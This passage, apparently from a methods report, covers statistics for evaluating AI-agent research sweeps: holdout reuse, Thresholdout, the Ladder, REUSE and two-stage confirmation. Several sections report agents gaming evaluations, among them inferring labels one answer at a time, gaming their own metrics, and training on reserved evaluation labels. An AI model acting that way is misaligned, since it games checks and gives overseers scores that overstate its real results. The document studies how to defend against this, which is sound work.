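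Less contrived analyses go wrong in the same way. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and a holdout set (data kept back for checking results) of the same size. Every example had 10,000 noise features and a random label. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

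*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. The agent's feedback was the average prediction error on six models. Across 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, hidden from the agent, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

### Limiting what the agent learns

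The possible damage depends on how much the agent learns about the test items. Suppose it receives ten yes-or-no answers before proposing a final candidate. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers. If the agent makes its random choices in advance, the answers alone determine the final candidate. The team can therefore treat the final test as one of 1,024 and apply a Bonferroni correction, which lowers a cut-off of 0.05 to about 0.00005.

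Exact scores reveal far more because a score on 1,000 items can take 1,001 values, so ten scores allow about 10³⁰ sequences. After correcting for that many sequences, a candidate in the running example would need a measured gain of about 16 points, four times the true gain of a real candidate.

Dwork and colleagues apply this counting argument to SparseValidate, a method that answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set and stops after a fixed number of positive answers. For 200 questions, allowing at most three positive answers reduces the number of possible answer sequences from 2²⁰⁰ to about 1.3 million.

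Their better-known method, Thresholdout, is often called the reusable holdout. The agent can use a training set freely but can query the holdout set only through the following procedure:

1. Calculate the candidate's average score on both sets.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, return the training score. The agent learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
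3. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and deduct one from a budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect an output. In the simulation above, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. In theory, the number of queries it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted queries stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a stricter alternative for confirming hypotheses, which returns only yes or no.

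For 2,000 queries, a tolerance of 4 points and 95% confidence, the theorem behind Thresholdout requires a holdout set of about 11.5 million items, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, so its success is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. If a submission beats the previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best score, so the contestant learns only that the attempt failed. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference. When Blum and Hardt ran the voting attack against 4,000 labels, scores on the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while those on the Ladder became only slightly biased.

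The Ladder's worst-case guarantee is also weak for small benchmarks. With 2,000 submissions and 1,000 items, it ensures only that the best score is accurate to within about 36 points. Unlike a significance test, the Ladder is meant to keep the best score accurate, not to check whether each step is a real improvement. A null candidate has about a 16% chance of clearing a margin of one standard error, so several accepted steps may be worthless even when the published best score is close to the truth.

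A sweep with several agents needs one Ladder for all of them, because agents that share a forum are in effect one contestant with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues apply the counting argument to promotion decisions. Their method, REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), ensures with probability at least 1 − α that every change promoted during a run is a true improvement. It therefore limits the FWER over the whole run, even though the agent adapts to earlier decisions. Each round has four steps:

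1. The agent proposes K candidates, using development data and the record of earlier promotions. It never sees a score from the evaluation set.
2. REUSE runs the candidates and the current system on the same evaluation items and calculates each candidate's p-value with the exact sign test.
3. A candidate passes if its p-value is at or below δ/2. The other half of δ goes towards a lower confidence bound on the size of the gain.
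4. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest measured gain, and tells the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any.

The error budget δ for each candidate depends on the round, t, and the number of earlier promotions, s:

δ = α × w × v / [C(t − 1, s) × Kˢ⁺¹], with w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(s + 1)(s + 2)].

The earlier promotions could have happened in C(t − 1, s) sets of rounds, and REUSE could have promoted any of K candidates in each of those rounds, so there are C(t − 1, s) × Kˢ possible histories. The extra factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w and v each add up to 1 over all rounds and all promotion counts, so by the union bound the total chance of an error is at most α.

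Take a test in round 200 after three promotions, with eight candidates per round and α at 0.05. There are about 662 million possible histories, and δ is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest true gain the test can reliably detect is approximately

√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where d is the share of items on which the candidate and the current system disagree. If they disagree on 10% of items, the candidate needs a true gain of about 6.3 points with 2,000 items, or 2.8 points with 10,000. With the running example's 20% disagreement and 1,000 items, it would need 12.6 points. Detecting the example's 4-point gains that late in a run would take about 10,000 items.

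Some of this strictness is unavoidable, because even promotion decisions reveal which changes were lucky. An agent can pair a useless change with a small real improvement, sized so that the pair passes only if the useless change also happens to score well. The promoted pair is a real improvement, but its promotion shows that the useless change was lucky. After enough promotions, the agent combines the lucky changes into a candidate with no true gain. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, this strategy eventually gets such a candidate promoted unless the threshold rises with the number of promotions at about the rate REUSE uses. Their construction uses graded scores, so it doesn't show how strict every pass/fail rule has to be.

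### False promotions in a live search

The forest-cover experiment described earlier compared REUSE with other promotion rules over 200 rounds, with 30 random seeds for each size of evaluation set. "True gain" is the final system's improvement in accuracy, in percentage points, on the 50,000 unused examples.

| Rule | Promotions per run, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs, 2,000 items | True gain, 2,000 items | False promotions in 30 runs, 10,000 items | True gain, 10,000 items |
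| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best measured gain | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Each test at 0.05 | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 items, promoting the best of the eight candidates whenever it had a measured gain led to 75 false promotions, or 19% of the total. Bonferroni and REUSE led to none, but the search gained only 2.35 points with Bonferroni, compared with 7.02 with REUSE.

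The false promotions did little harm, since the final system was as good under the best-measured-gain rule as under REUSE. Its measured gain on the reused items was only 0.43 points higher than its true gain. Bonferroni also made no false promotions at either size, although its guarantee doesn't cover adaptive reuse. The agent in this experiment, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, evidently didn't exploit the evaluation set in the way described in the stacking example.

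REUSE may outperform Bonferroni partly because it gives more of its error budget to early tests, while Bonferroni divides its budget equally among the rounds. If the agent submits one candidate at a time, REUSE's cut-off for the first test is 0.00625, which is 200 times Bonferroni's 0.00003. Early changes to a weak system often bring the largest gains, and every later round builds on them, so missing one hurts the rest of the search.

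Follow-up experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that this was not the main reason. REUSE also screened its drafts on 20,000 development examples and sent only about four per run to the evaluation set. Only those submissions count as rounds in the formula, so δ never became very small. Even a fourth submission after three promotions has a cut-off twice as lenient as Bonferroni's. In ten new runs per setting, weighting every submission equally produced a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the usual weights.

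When REUSE instead tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round, it lost its advantage. With 2,000 items, it made 1.0 promotions per run, compared with 1.3 for Bonferroni, and with 10,000 items it made 3.3, compared with Bonferroni's 6.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having plenty of development data and using the evaluation set rarely. Bonferroni might have done about as well with the same screening and a correction for a small, fixed number of submissions, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that.

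Screening alone did not always keep out worthless candidates. With only 500 development examples and a lower threshold for submission, nine reached the evaluation set in ten runs, and REUSE rejected all of them. When the researchers removed the final test, there were six false promotions.

This task had plenty of labelled examples. A safety team with 1,000 difficult test items in total may have no comparable development set and may be looking for smaller gains. REUSE also wouldn't have covered the August study by Chen and colleagues, because their agents saw benchmark scores on a shared leaderboard.

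### Evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years, with less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) starts from two older studies of this reuse. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but most of the improvements made on the old ones carried over. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final scores in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and found little substantial overfitting.

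Blum and Hardt had seen the same thing in one Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions, where the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard produced almost the same ranking. Their suggested explanation was that if people use a benchmark only to check whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule and learn little else about the test items.

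Bertran and colleagues tested a related explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. Their agents, running Claude Opus, improved models on eight datasets covering tables, images, text and reward modelling. A second agent summarised each improved method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data, without access to the validation set that had guided the search.

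The third agent came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 methods. With a blank summary it did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information. A slightly longer summary, for a sentence-sentiment task, contained only the name of a standard pretrained model and its training settings. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of thousands of validation examples.

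In another experiment, the researchers replaced the numerical scores with a single bit indicating whether the agent's model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well as, or slightly better than, agents given full scores. Using one bit per attempt also makes it possible to count the feedback sequences an agent could receive, and so to bound the error in measured accuracy. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the simplest version of the bound is 2.4 points either side of the measured accuracy for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

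Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation examples, told them to maximise the validation score above all else, and made some validation sets smaller or noisier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. None of those 38 results could be reproduced from a 128-token summary, while 58 of the other 64 could.

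This is good evidence against gross overfitting but weaker evidence about small gains. At 90% accuracy, a reproduced model could be more than 4 points worse and still count as a success, so the check could miss an error as large as the real gains in the running example. The deliberate overfitting was also crude, since the agents trained directly on the validation examples. Slow adaptation to scores might inflate a result only slightly and leave it easy to reproduce.

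### When reuse matters

The two sets of findings are compatible because a search can accept many useless changes and still finish with a nearly accurate score. In the forest-cover experiment, 19% of promotions were false, but the final gain was overstated by only 0.43 points. Studies of benchmark reuse mostly measure this overstatement. That may be enough for a team that wants one better model, but a team that wants to know which safety interventions work needs to know whether each promotion was correct.

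The size of the gains relative to the noise also matters. Bertran and colleagues' classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, and some improvements were very large, such as a rise in accuracy from about 57% to 75% on a synthetic gene-expression task. A point or two of accumulated luck makes little difference to a gain that large, but luck could account for much of a 4-point gain on 1,000 items, or all of a 4-point gain on 200. The prediction methods in *cua-speedrun* overfitted so badly partly because the agent tuned them to only six models.

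Agents can also lose performance by relying on a reused validation score. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of tasks based on Kaggle contests. In those experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to reuse and to agents gaming their own reported metrics, and adds that bugs can also inflate validation scores. Reuse can't explain all of the gap, because choosing by test score also favors submissions that got lucky on the test set.

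How the agents use the feedback matters most. Agents in the compression experiments mostly used it to choose between broad strategies, but some in Wen and colleagues' April study changed one answer at a time to work out the correct labels. A one-bit reply wouldn't stop this if it reported any improvement, however small, because each reply would reveal whether the changed answer was right. Requiring a minimum improvement makes this much harder, since changing one answer in 1,000 moves the score by only 0.1 points.

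A team that has to reuse a benchmark should give its agents detailed scores only on separate development items. The sealed benchmark should return only accept or reject decisions, with a required margin and a submission limit set in advance. If the agents have already seen the benchmark's scores, hiding them for the last few candidates won't make it independent again, so the final check needs new data.

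## Screening first and confirming on new data

New data are expensive, but a team doesn't need them for every candidate. It can let the agents reuse one set of items freely and save the new items for the candidates that look best. This two-stage design has four steps:

1. Before the sweep, divide the items into a screening set and a confirmation set, and store the confirmation set where the agents can't read it.
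2. Score every candidate on the screening set.
3. Freeze a shortlist, including each candidate's exact code or weights, the test and the error limit.
4. Test each shortlisted candidate once on the confirmation set, and correct for the number of candidates on the shortlist.

The last step leaves out every candidate that missed the shortlist. This resembles the loophole described earlier, in which a second research group tests one promising variable without a correction, except that the second group used the same data as the first and this step uses new data.

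### Why any shortlist will do

A null candidate may reach the shortlist through luck, or because the agents tuned it to the screening items. Neither helps it on the confirmation items, which are a separate random sample, so its chance of a p-value at or below 0.05 there is still at most 5%. If the shortlist has K candidates and the team tests each at α/K, the union bound keeps the FWER at or below α. This holds for every shortlist the search could have produced, so it holds for the whole procedure. For the same reason, Holm's procedure also controls the FWER, and BH controls the FDR if the confirmation results meet its usual condition on dependence.

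The argument fails if the confirmation data influenced anything before the test, including the proposals, the length of the shortlist or the decision to stop searching.

David Cox analysed a simple version of data splitting in 1975, and Vovk (2020) revisits it in *A note on data splitting with e-values*. An analyst has samples from several groups, one of which may have an average above zero, and uses part of each sample to pick the group with the highest average. The analyst then tests only that group on the rest of its data. With ten groups, a true effect of four standard errors and a 1% significance level, this method picks and confirms the right group 64% of the time if 40% of the data is used for picking. The rate falls to 54% if 20% is used and 53% if 60% is used. A corrected test on all the data finds the right group 82% of the time.

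Splitting a fixed dataset loses some power. A sweep can more than make up for this loss because the team chooses how many evaluations each candidate gets, and the second stage skips candidates that already look bad.

### The running example in two stages

Suppose the team screens all 2,000 candidates on 500 items, which takes 1 million evaluations. The standard error is 2 points, so a real candidate's gain averages two standard errors. The 400 candidates with the highest measured gains, all above about 1.9 points, include about 85 of the 100 real candidates.

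The team then tests these 400 on 2,500 new items, using another million evaluations. The standard error falls to 0.89 points, and a Bonferroni correction for 400 tests requires a gain of about 3.3 points. About 67 real improvements pass, or 68 with Holm's procedure. The one-stage design with Bonferroni also used 2 million evaluations and limited the FWER to 5%, but it found only 11. With BH at 10%, the two-stage design finds about 84 real improvements and accepts seven null candidates, while the one-stage design found 54 and accepted five or six.

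The table shows the results with Holm's procedure for other shortlists, with the same million evaluations for confirmation.

| Shortlist | New items per candidate | Real candidates on the shortlist | Real candidates confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10,000 | 52 | 52 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 70 | 70 |
| 300 | 3,333 | 79 | 75 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 85 | 68 |
| 800 | 1,250 | 95 | 24 |

With a shortlist of 100, nearly every real candidate on the list is confirmed, but screening has removed the other 48 real candidates. A shortlist of 800 keeps 95 real candidates, but each is tested on so few items that most fail confirmation. The best length here is about 300. The share of the budget used for screening matters less. With the best shortlist length for each split, using a quarter of the budget for screening finds about 67 real improvements, and using three quarters finds about 74.

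These designs use the same number of evaluations but different numbers of items. One stage needs 1,000 items, a shortlist of 400 needs 3,000 in total, and a shortlist of 100 needs 10,500. If the team had only 1,000 items and split them equally between the two stages, a shortlist of 100 would yield about five real improvements, compared with 11 from one stage. A team short of items should therefore split them only if the search is adaptive, because an adaptive search makes the one-stage result unreliable.

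Screening can be rough, because a mistake there wastes confirmation tests or misses a candidate but doesn't cause a false acceptance by itself. *RoboPhD* (2026) reports that, under a fixed evaluation budget, the prompt optimiser GEPA could try about seven candidates with 200 validation examples and about 13 with 100. Test scores were better with the smaller set in all eight paired comparisons, although it made overfitting more likely.

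### Dividing the data

The team should split the items at random, keeping all items from the same scenario or template on the same side. It should log the split before the sweep, because trying several splits and reporting the best is another form of multiple testing.

Cox's main objection to the method was that two people who split the same data differently can get different answers. In Vovk's simulations, whether a moderate effect was significant often depended on the split. Vovk's remedy is to average the e-values from many random splits, which gives another valid e-value. This takes little compute for a fixed dataset, but an adaptive sweep would need a new search for every split, because the agents' proposals depend on the items they were scored on.

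Data fission and data thinning divide the information in each result instead of dividing the items. Suppose a measured gain X is normally distributed with a known standard error s. The team generates random noise Z with the same standard error, screens on X + Z and confirms on X − Z. These are jointly normal and their covariance is s² − s² = 0, so they are independent. Each has twice the variance of X, as if it came from half the items. This is useful when there are too few scenarios to divide. However, the agents must never see X, and the noise must have the same correlations between candidates as the original errors. That is hard to arrange while agents are still inventing candidates, so dividing the items is usually simpler.

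A random split also makes the two sets alike, so it can't show whether a gain will carry over to different situations. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured how well gains carried over to a later year. Their agents improved code that trains a model to predict late flights, and checked their progress on flights from 2006. The researchers scored the final programs on a million other flights from 2006, which no agent had seen. The 446 programs that followed the data rules gained 0.028 on average in AUC, a measure of how well a model separates late flights from punctual ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On a million flights from 2007, they gained only 0.009 on average, and 33 of them did worse than the starting code, while none had on the 2006 flights.

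The gains on new 2006 flights were real, but two thirds of the average gain didn't last into the next year. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem with weak-to-strong supervision. They took two ideas that their agents had developed on chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding. One worked on both and the other failed on coding. A top idea improved a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. A team that plans to use an intervention on later models or against new attacks should include some of those models or attacks in the confirmation set.

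### Pooling the two stages

Genome studies often use the same design, testing many genetic markers on some participants and only the best markers on the rest. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (Skol and colleagues, 2006) showed that pooling the data from both stages almost always gives more power than testing the second stage alone, even though the pooled test has to correct for every marker in the first stage. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that pooling uses the strength of each marker's first-stage result, while testing the second stage alone uses only the fact that the marker passed the first.

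In the running example, pooling would confirm about 72 real improvements instead of 68. Those four extra confirmations aren't worth having if the agents adapted to the screening items. Suppose they tuned a null candidate until it showed a gain of 8 points on those 500 items. It would then have about a 0.5% chance of passing in the pooled data, nearly 200 times the 0.0025% that the correction allows. Geneticists can pool safely because they choose the markers before seeing any results. A team should pool only if it also fixed its candidates in advance.

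### Retraining and dropping losers early

A team that wants to select a training recipe, not just one checkpoint, should retrain each shortlisted recipe with new seeds before confirming it, because screening favours recipes that happened to get a good seed.

Seed variation favors a shorter shortlist. With the 2-point standard deviation assumed earlier, screening single runs would put about 68 real recipes on a shortlist of 400. Suppose the team has enough compute for 2,000 new training runs and scores each on a different 500 items. Five runs for each of 400 recipes would confirm about 21 real ones, while ten runs for each of 200 would confirm about 43. Either choice takes about 1,000 GPU-hours, as much as training every candidate once.

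The team can save evaluations by dropping candidates partway through confirmation, which statisticians call stopping for futility. In the checkpoint example with a shortlist of 400, it could test each candidate on 500 of the 2,500 new items and drop any with no measured gain. This would eliminate half the null candidates and save about a third of the confirmation evaluations, while losing less than one real improvement on average. Dropping candidates early needs no extra correction because it can only reduce the number of acceptances, but the team must still correct for all 400 candidates. Accepting a candidate early, however, requires an anytime-valid test or a stricter cut-off.

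### How many rounds a sealed set supports

A sealed set can be used for only one round of confirmation if the team sees the scores. Even if every candidate fails, the team learns which ideas not to try again, so a second shortlist would no longer be independent of the set.

A team that expects several rounds should divide the sealed items in advance. With 10,000 items, it could run four rounds of 2,500 and limit the FWER to 1.25% in each, which would keep the overall FWER within 5%. A round like the one in the example would then find about 59 real improvements instead of 68. After each round, the agents can use the opened items for screening. Restricting feedback, as described in the previous section, can allow a team to use one set for more rounds, but it makes the tests stricter.

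### The layers of the August study

Chen and colleagues used three layers of evaluation for each alignment failure. The agents optimised their scores on three to five visible benchmarks, although they never saw the test items. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the top three methods on the leaderboard. Finally, they ran the chosen method through Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model being tested and has a judge score its behaviour from 1 to 10. They did not use these audit results to select anything.

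The visible scores can identify promising methods but can't give an unbiased estimate of their gains, because the agents kept building on them.

The hidden benchmark gives a fair test of the leaderboard's top method, because that method led before anyone used the hidden scores. If none of the methods had any effect, the top methods would beat the untrained models in all ten comparisons only about once in 1,000 times. The hidden score of the method chosen from the top three is less reliable. If the three were equally good and their errors were independent, picking the highest scorer would inflate its score by about 2.7 points with 200 items and 20% disagreement. The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to check the chosen methods on larger models, so some luck in its items could carry over to those results.

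A method can also pass a single hidden benchmark but work only in some settings. In a separate experiment, the agents optimised just one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark and 69% on the hidden one. But it closed only 2% on a third benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a fourth.

The audit is the strongest layer of evidence because it used new scenarios and its results were not used to choose the methods. The chosen methods outperformed the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so its blind spots could affect the whole audit. Each audit also targeted the same mechanism as the benchmarks, so a model that lies less under pressure in the audit might still lie when instructed to.

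For two failures, the researchers also audited methods lower on the leaderboard, 100 times each. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the bottom 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Four methods per failure are too few to show how audit scores change with rank, but these results support confirming more than the top three methods. They also show that training with a method whose benchmark score is barely positive can leave a model behaving worse than before.

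In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of improving an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint. Petri could not serve as an independent test there because it was the score the agent optimised. The best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model, but the 65% is biased upward, like any score selected for being the highest.

### How confirmation can fail

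Information can leak even if the agents can't open the confirmation file. A researcher who has seen the confirmation results may suggest the next idea, or the agents may know a public benchmark from their training data. Most of the hidden benchmarks in the August study were public, and the agents could search the web. Bertran and colleagues suggest using data collected after the model's training cut-off. Telling the agents that a hidden test exists may also help. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, agents stopped memorising the data outright once their instructions included a paragraph about a hidden test.

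Confirming a result on new data doesn't always reveal that a run broke the rules. In one of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiments, ten of 312 runs trained on labels reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring. The seven highest scores on the hidden 2006 flights all came from these ten runs, and rule-breaking runs also did best on the 2007 flights. A team should therefore check the code of every shortlisted candidate before confirming it.

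When confirmation items nearly duplicate screening items, a candidate that got lucky in screening tends to get lucky again in confirmation. In the running example with a shortlist of 400, suppose 500 of the 2,500 confirmation items were close copies of the screening items. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance would rise from about 4% to 17%, even if the agents didn't adapt. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough if the same template produced items in both sets.

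Finally, a large confirmation set can contain too few failures. With a shortlist of 400 and a Bonferroni correction, a candidate that causes no new failures must fix at least 13 failures to pass the exact sign test. If the baseline fails on 1% of items, 2,500 items contain about 25 failures, and a candidate that prevents half of them will pass only about half the time. If the baseline fails on 0.1% of items, even a perfect candidate will almost never pass. The team then needs harder items that trigger the failure more often, or a much shorter shortlist with many more items for each candidate.

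## Estimating how good the selected winner is

A winner can be a real improvement and still have an overstated gain. In the running example, the top scorer of the 2,000 is null in fewer than one sweep in 1,000, so a test would be right to accept it. But its measured gain would average about 7.5 points, while its true gain is 4. This gap matters to a team deciding whether the candidate is worth its extra compute or beats a rival method.

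The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again on new data, as in the confirmation stage described above. The methods in this section are for teams that have only the data they used to pick the winner.

### The size of the winner's curse

The luckiest of about 2,000 independent null candidates would show a gain of about 4.8 points on average, which is 3.4 standard errors. The expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution is a little below √(2 ln m), which is 3.9 for 2,000 draws. This maximum grows very slowly with m, so 20,000 null candidates would raise the best apparent gain only to about 5.7 points. Using four times as many test items would halve the apparent gain, because it would halve the standard error.

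The problem is smaller when candidates share luck, because luck that helps every candidate equally doesn't affect which one wins. If every pair of null candidates had a correlation of 0.5, the best of 2,000 would show an average gain of 3.4 points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated searches in which every candidate was equally good, answering about 60% of questions correctly. It took the best score on 500 questions as each search's reported result and compared it with the best score from a search of only three candidates.

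| Candidates searched | Average inflation of the best score | Chance of beating the search of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 points | 48% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 62% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 76% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 86% |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 94% |

A comparison of best scores therefore partly reflects how many attempts each side made. Chen and colleagues had this problem in August when they compared their agents with experienced human researchers on seven alignment failures. For each failure, they compared the best of roughly 150 agent scores with the best of one to seven human ideas. They acknowledge that the best agent score is biased upward. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

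### Simultaneous and conditional inference

Suppose the winner of a sweep of 2,000 experiments has a measured gain of 6.1 points, or 4.3 standard errors, and the runner-up has a gain of 4.1 standard errors. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the winner's gain runs from 3.3 to 8.9 points, but it doesn't account for the winner having been selected for its high measured gain.

One remedy is to make the intervals for all 2,000 candidates wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains its candidate's true gain. The winner's interval is then valid however the team chose the winner. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 4.2 standard errors either side of the measured gain, so the winner's runs from 0.1 to 12.0 points. The matching one-sided p-value is

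2,000 × P(Z > 4.3) = 2,000 × 0.0000085 ≈ 0.017,

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is strong evidence that the winner is real, but the interval reveals very little about the size of the gain.

The upper end of the interval is higher than it needs to be if the team simply picked the candidate with the top score. The winner's true gain can't exceed that of the truly best candidate, and the winner's measured gain is at least as high as that candidate's. So if the standard errors are equal, an uncorrected upper limit that would be valid for the best candidate is also valid for the winner, and the interval can stop at 8.9 points.

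Sun and colleagues use simultaneous bounds to certify the total gain from a search. Whenever REUSE promotes a change, it adds the lower confidence bound on that change's gain to a running total, or adds zero if the bound is negative. With the chosen probability, all the bounds hold at once, so the total is a lower limit on the improvement since the search began.

Conditional inference takes a different approach. It considers only those imagined repetitions of the sweep in which this candidate won. If the errors are independent and the runner-up's score is held at 4.1, the candidate wins only when it scores above 4.1. The p-value is therefore the chance that a null candidate scores at least 4.3, given that it scores above 4.1:

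P(Z > 4.3) / P(Z > 4.1) = 0.0000085 / 0.0000207 ≈ 0.41.

The winner that easily passed with Bonferroni now has no significant evidence in its favour. The conditional guarantee is appealing because it holds separately for each candidate that might win. A simultaneous guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners, so it can fail more often for a candidate that wins only when it is very lucky.

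### Why near-ties ruin the conditional test

The test conditions on a score above 4.1, so the winner's lead over the runner-up is almost the only evidence left. That lead is about 0.2 standard errors. A null candidate that scored above 4.1 would typically exceed it by the same amount, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so fast. The winner would need a score of about 4.75 to reach a p-value of 0.05.

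The conditional test can give a smaller p-value than Bonferroni when the runner-up is far behind the winner. Bonferroni multiplies the winner's ordinary p-value by 2,000, while the conditional test divides it by the runner-up's p-value. The conditional result is therefore smaller whenever the runner-up's p-value is above 1/2,000, which means a score below about 3.3 standard errors. With a runner-up at 3.0 standard errors, the conditional p-value would be 0.006.

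Near-ties for first place are most common in the most successful sweeps, because these have many good candidates. In the running example, the winner would pass the conditional test at the 0.05 level in only about one sweep in five, although it would almost always pass with a Bonferroni correction. Correlated errors help a little because they make the difference between two scores less noisy. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value of 0.41 would fall to about 0.18.

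*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) describes a hybrid method that limits how wide the interval can get after a near-tie. The team first uses a small part of its error limit, such as 0.5 of the 5 percentage points, to compute a very wide simultaneous interval. It then uses the rest for the conditional calculation, assuming that the true gain lies inside that interval. The final interval can never extend beyond the wide one. The drawback is that the guarantee holds only on average across the possible winners, not separately for each one.

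The table shows 95% intervals for the winner's true gain, in percentage points, when its measured gain is 6.1. The calculations assume independent errors.

| Method | Runner-up at 4.1 standard errors | Runner-up at 3.0 standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 3.3 to 8.9 | 3.3 to 8.9 |
| Simultaneous (Bonferroni) | 0.1 to 12.0 | 0.1 to 12.0 |
| Conditional | −20 to 8.1 | 1.6 to 8.8 |
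| Hybrid | −0.6 to 8.2 | 1.5 to 8.9 |

After the near-tie, the conditional interval for the winner's effect includes a 20-point increase in the failure rate. The hybrid interval is nearly as good as the simultaneous one in that case, and nearly as good as the conditional one when the runner-up is further behind. It is the best default of the three for a team that doesn't know how close the runner-up will be.

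Locally simultaneous inference, developed by Zrnic and Fithian, also avoids the problem with near-ties. It uses a small part of the error limit to rule out candidates that could not plausibly have won, then computes simultaneous intervals for the rest. A close runner-up stays on the list of plausible winners. If 1,900 of the 2,000 candidates had damaged the model too badly to have any chance of winning, the team would correct for only 100, and the interval would extend about 5.0 points either side instead of 6.0. The method would not narrow the interval in the running example, where luck could have put any of the candidates first.

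### Evaluating the search instead of the winner

Zhang and colleagues estimate how well a rule for choosing from a shortlist performs on average, rather than how good this particular winner is. This average is more useful to a team that will run the same kind of search again.

The SIREN method starts after the search ends, with a frozen shortlist and evaluation items that the search never used. It randomly splits the items into two halves, uses one half to give each candidate a weight that rises with its score, and uses the other to measure the weighted average performance. It repeats this over ten splits and averages the results. It calculates a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the items, which accounts for both the noise in the scores and the items' effect on the candidates' weights.

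Zhang and colleagues use weights because near-ties also make intervals less reliable here. In a simulation with two candidates, they compared smooth weights with picking the higher scorer in each split. When one candidate was slightly better, nominal 95% intervals for the pick-the-best rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, because the winner kept changing from split to split and the intervals didn't account for this. With smooth weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

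SIREN was also tested on prompts for 11 open models answering mathematics and law questions. The best score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method. At the setting used, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. The best candidate should beat that average even without any luck, so the 1.0 to 3.1 points are not a measure of the winner's curse.

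A fairer comparison measures each method's error against the performance it is meant to estimate. On that basis, the average error was 0.22 points for reporting the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each method was right about whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's curse was therefore negligible in these experiments, probably in part because the evaluation questions were separate from those used for tuning.

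### When an agent decides what to report

Conditional inference and the hybrid method need a known selection rule, such as taking the highest score. Simultaneous intervals work with any rule, but only if the team lists the candidates in advance. An agent analysing results may meet neither condition, because it can choose the metric, subgroup and statistical model after looking at the data, using a process nobody can write down.

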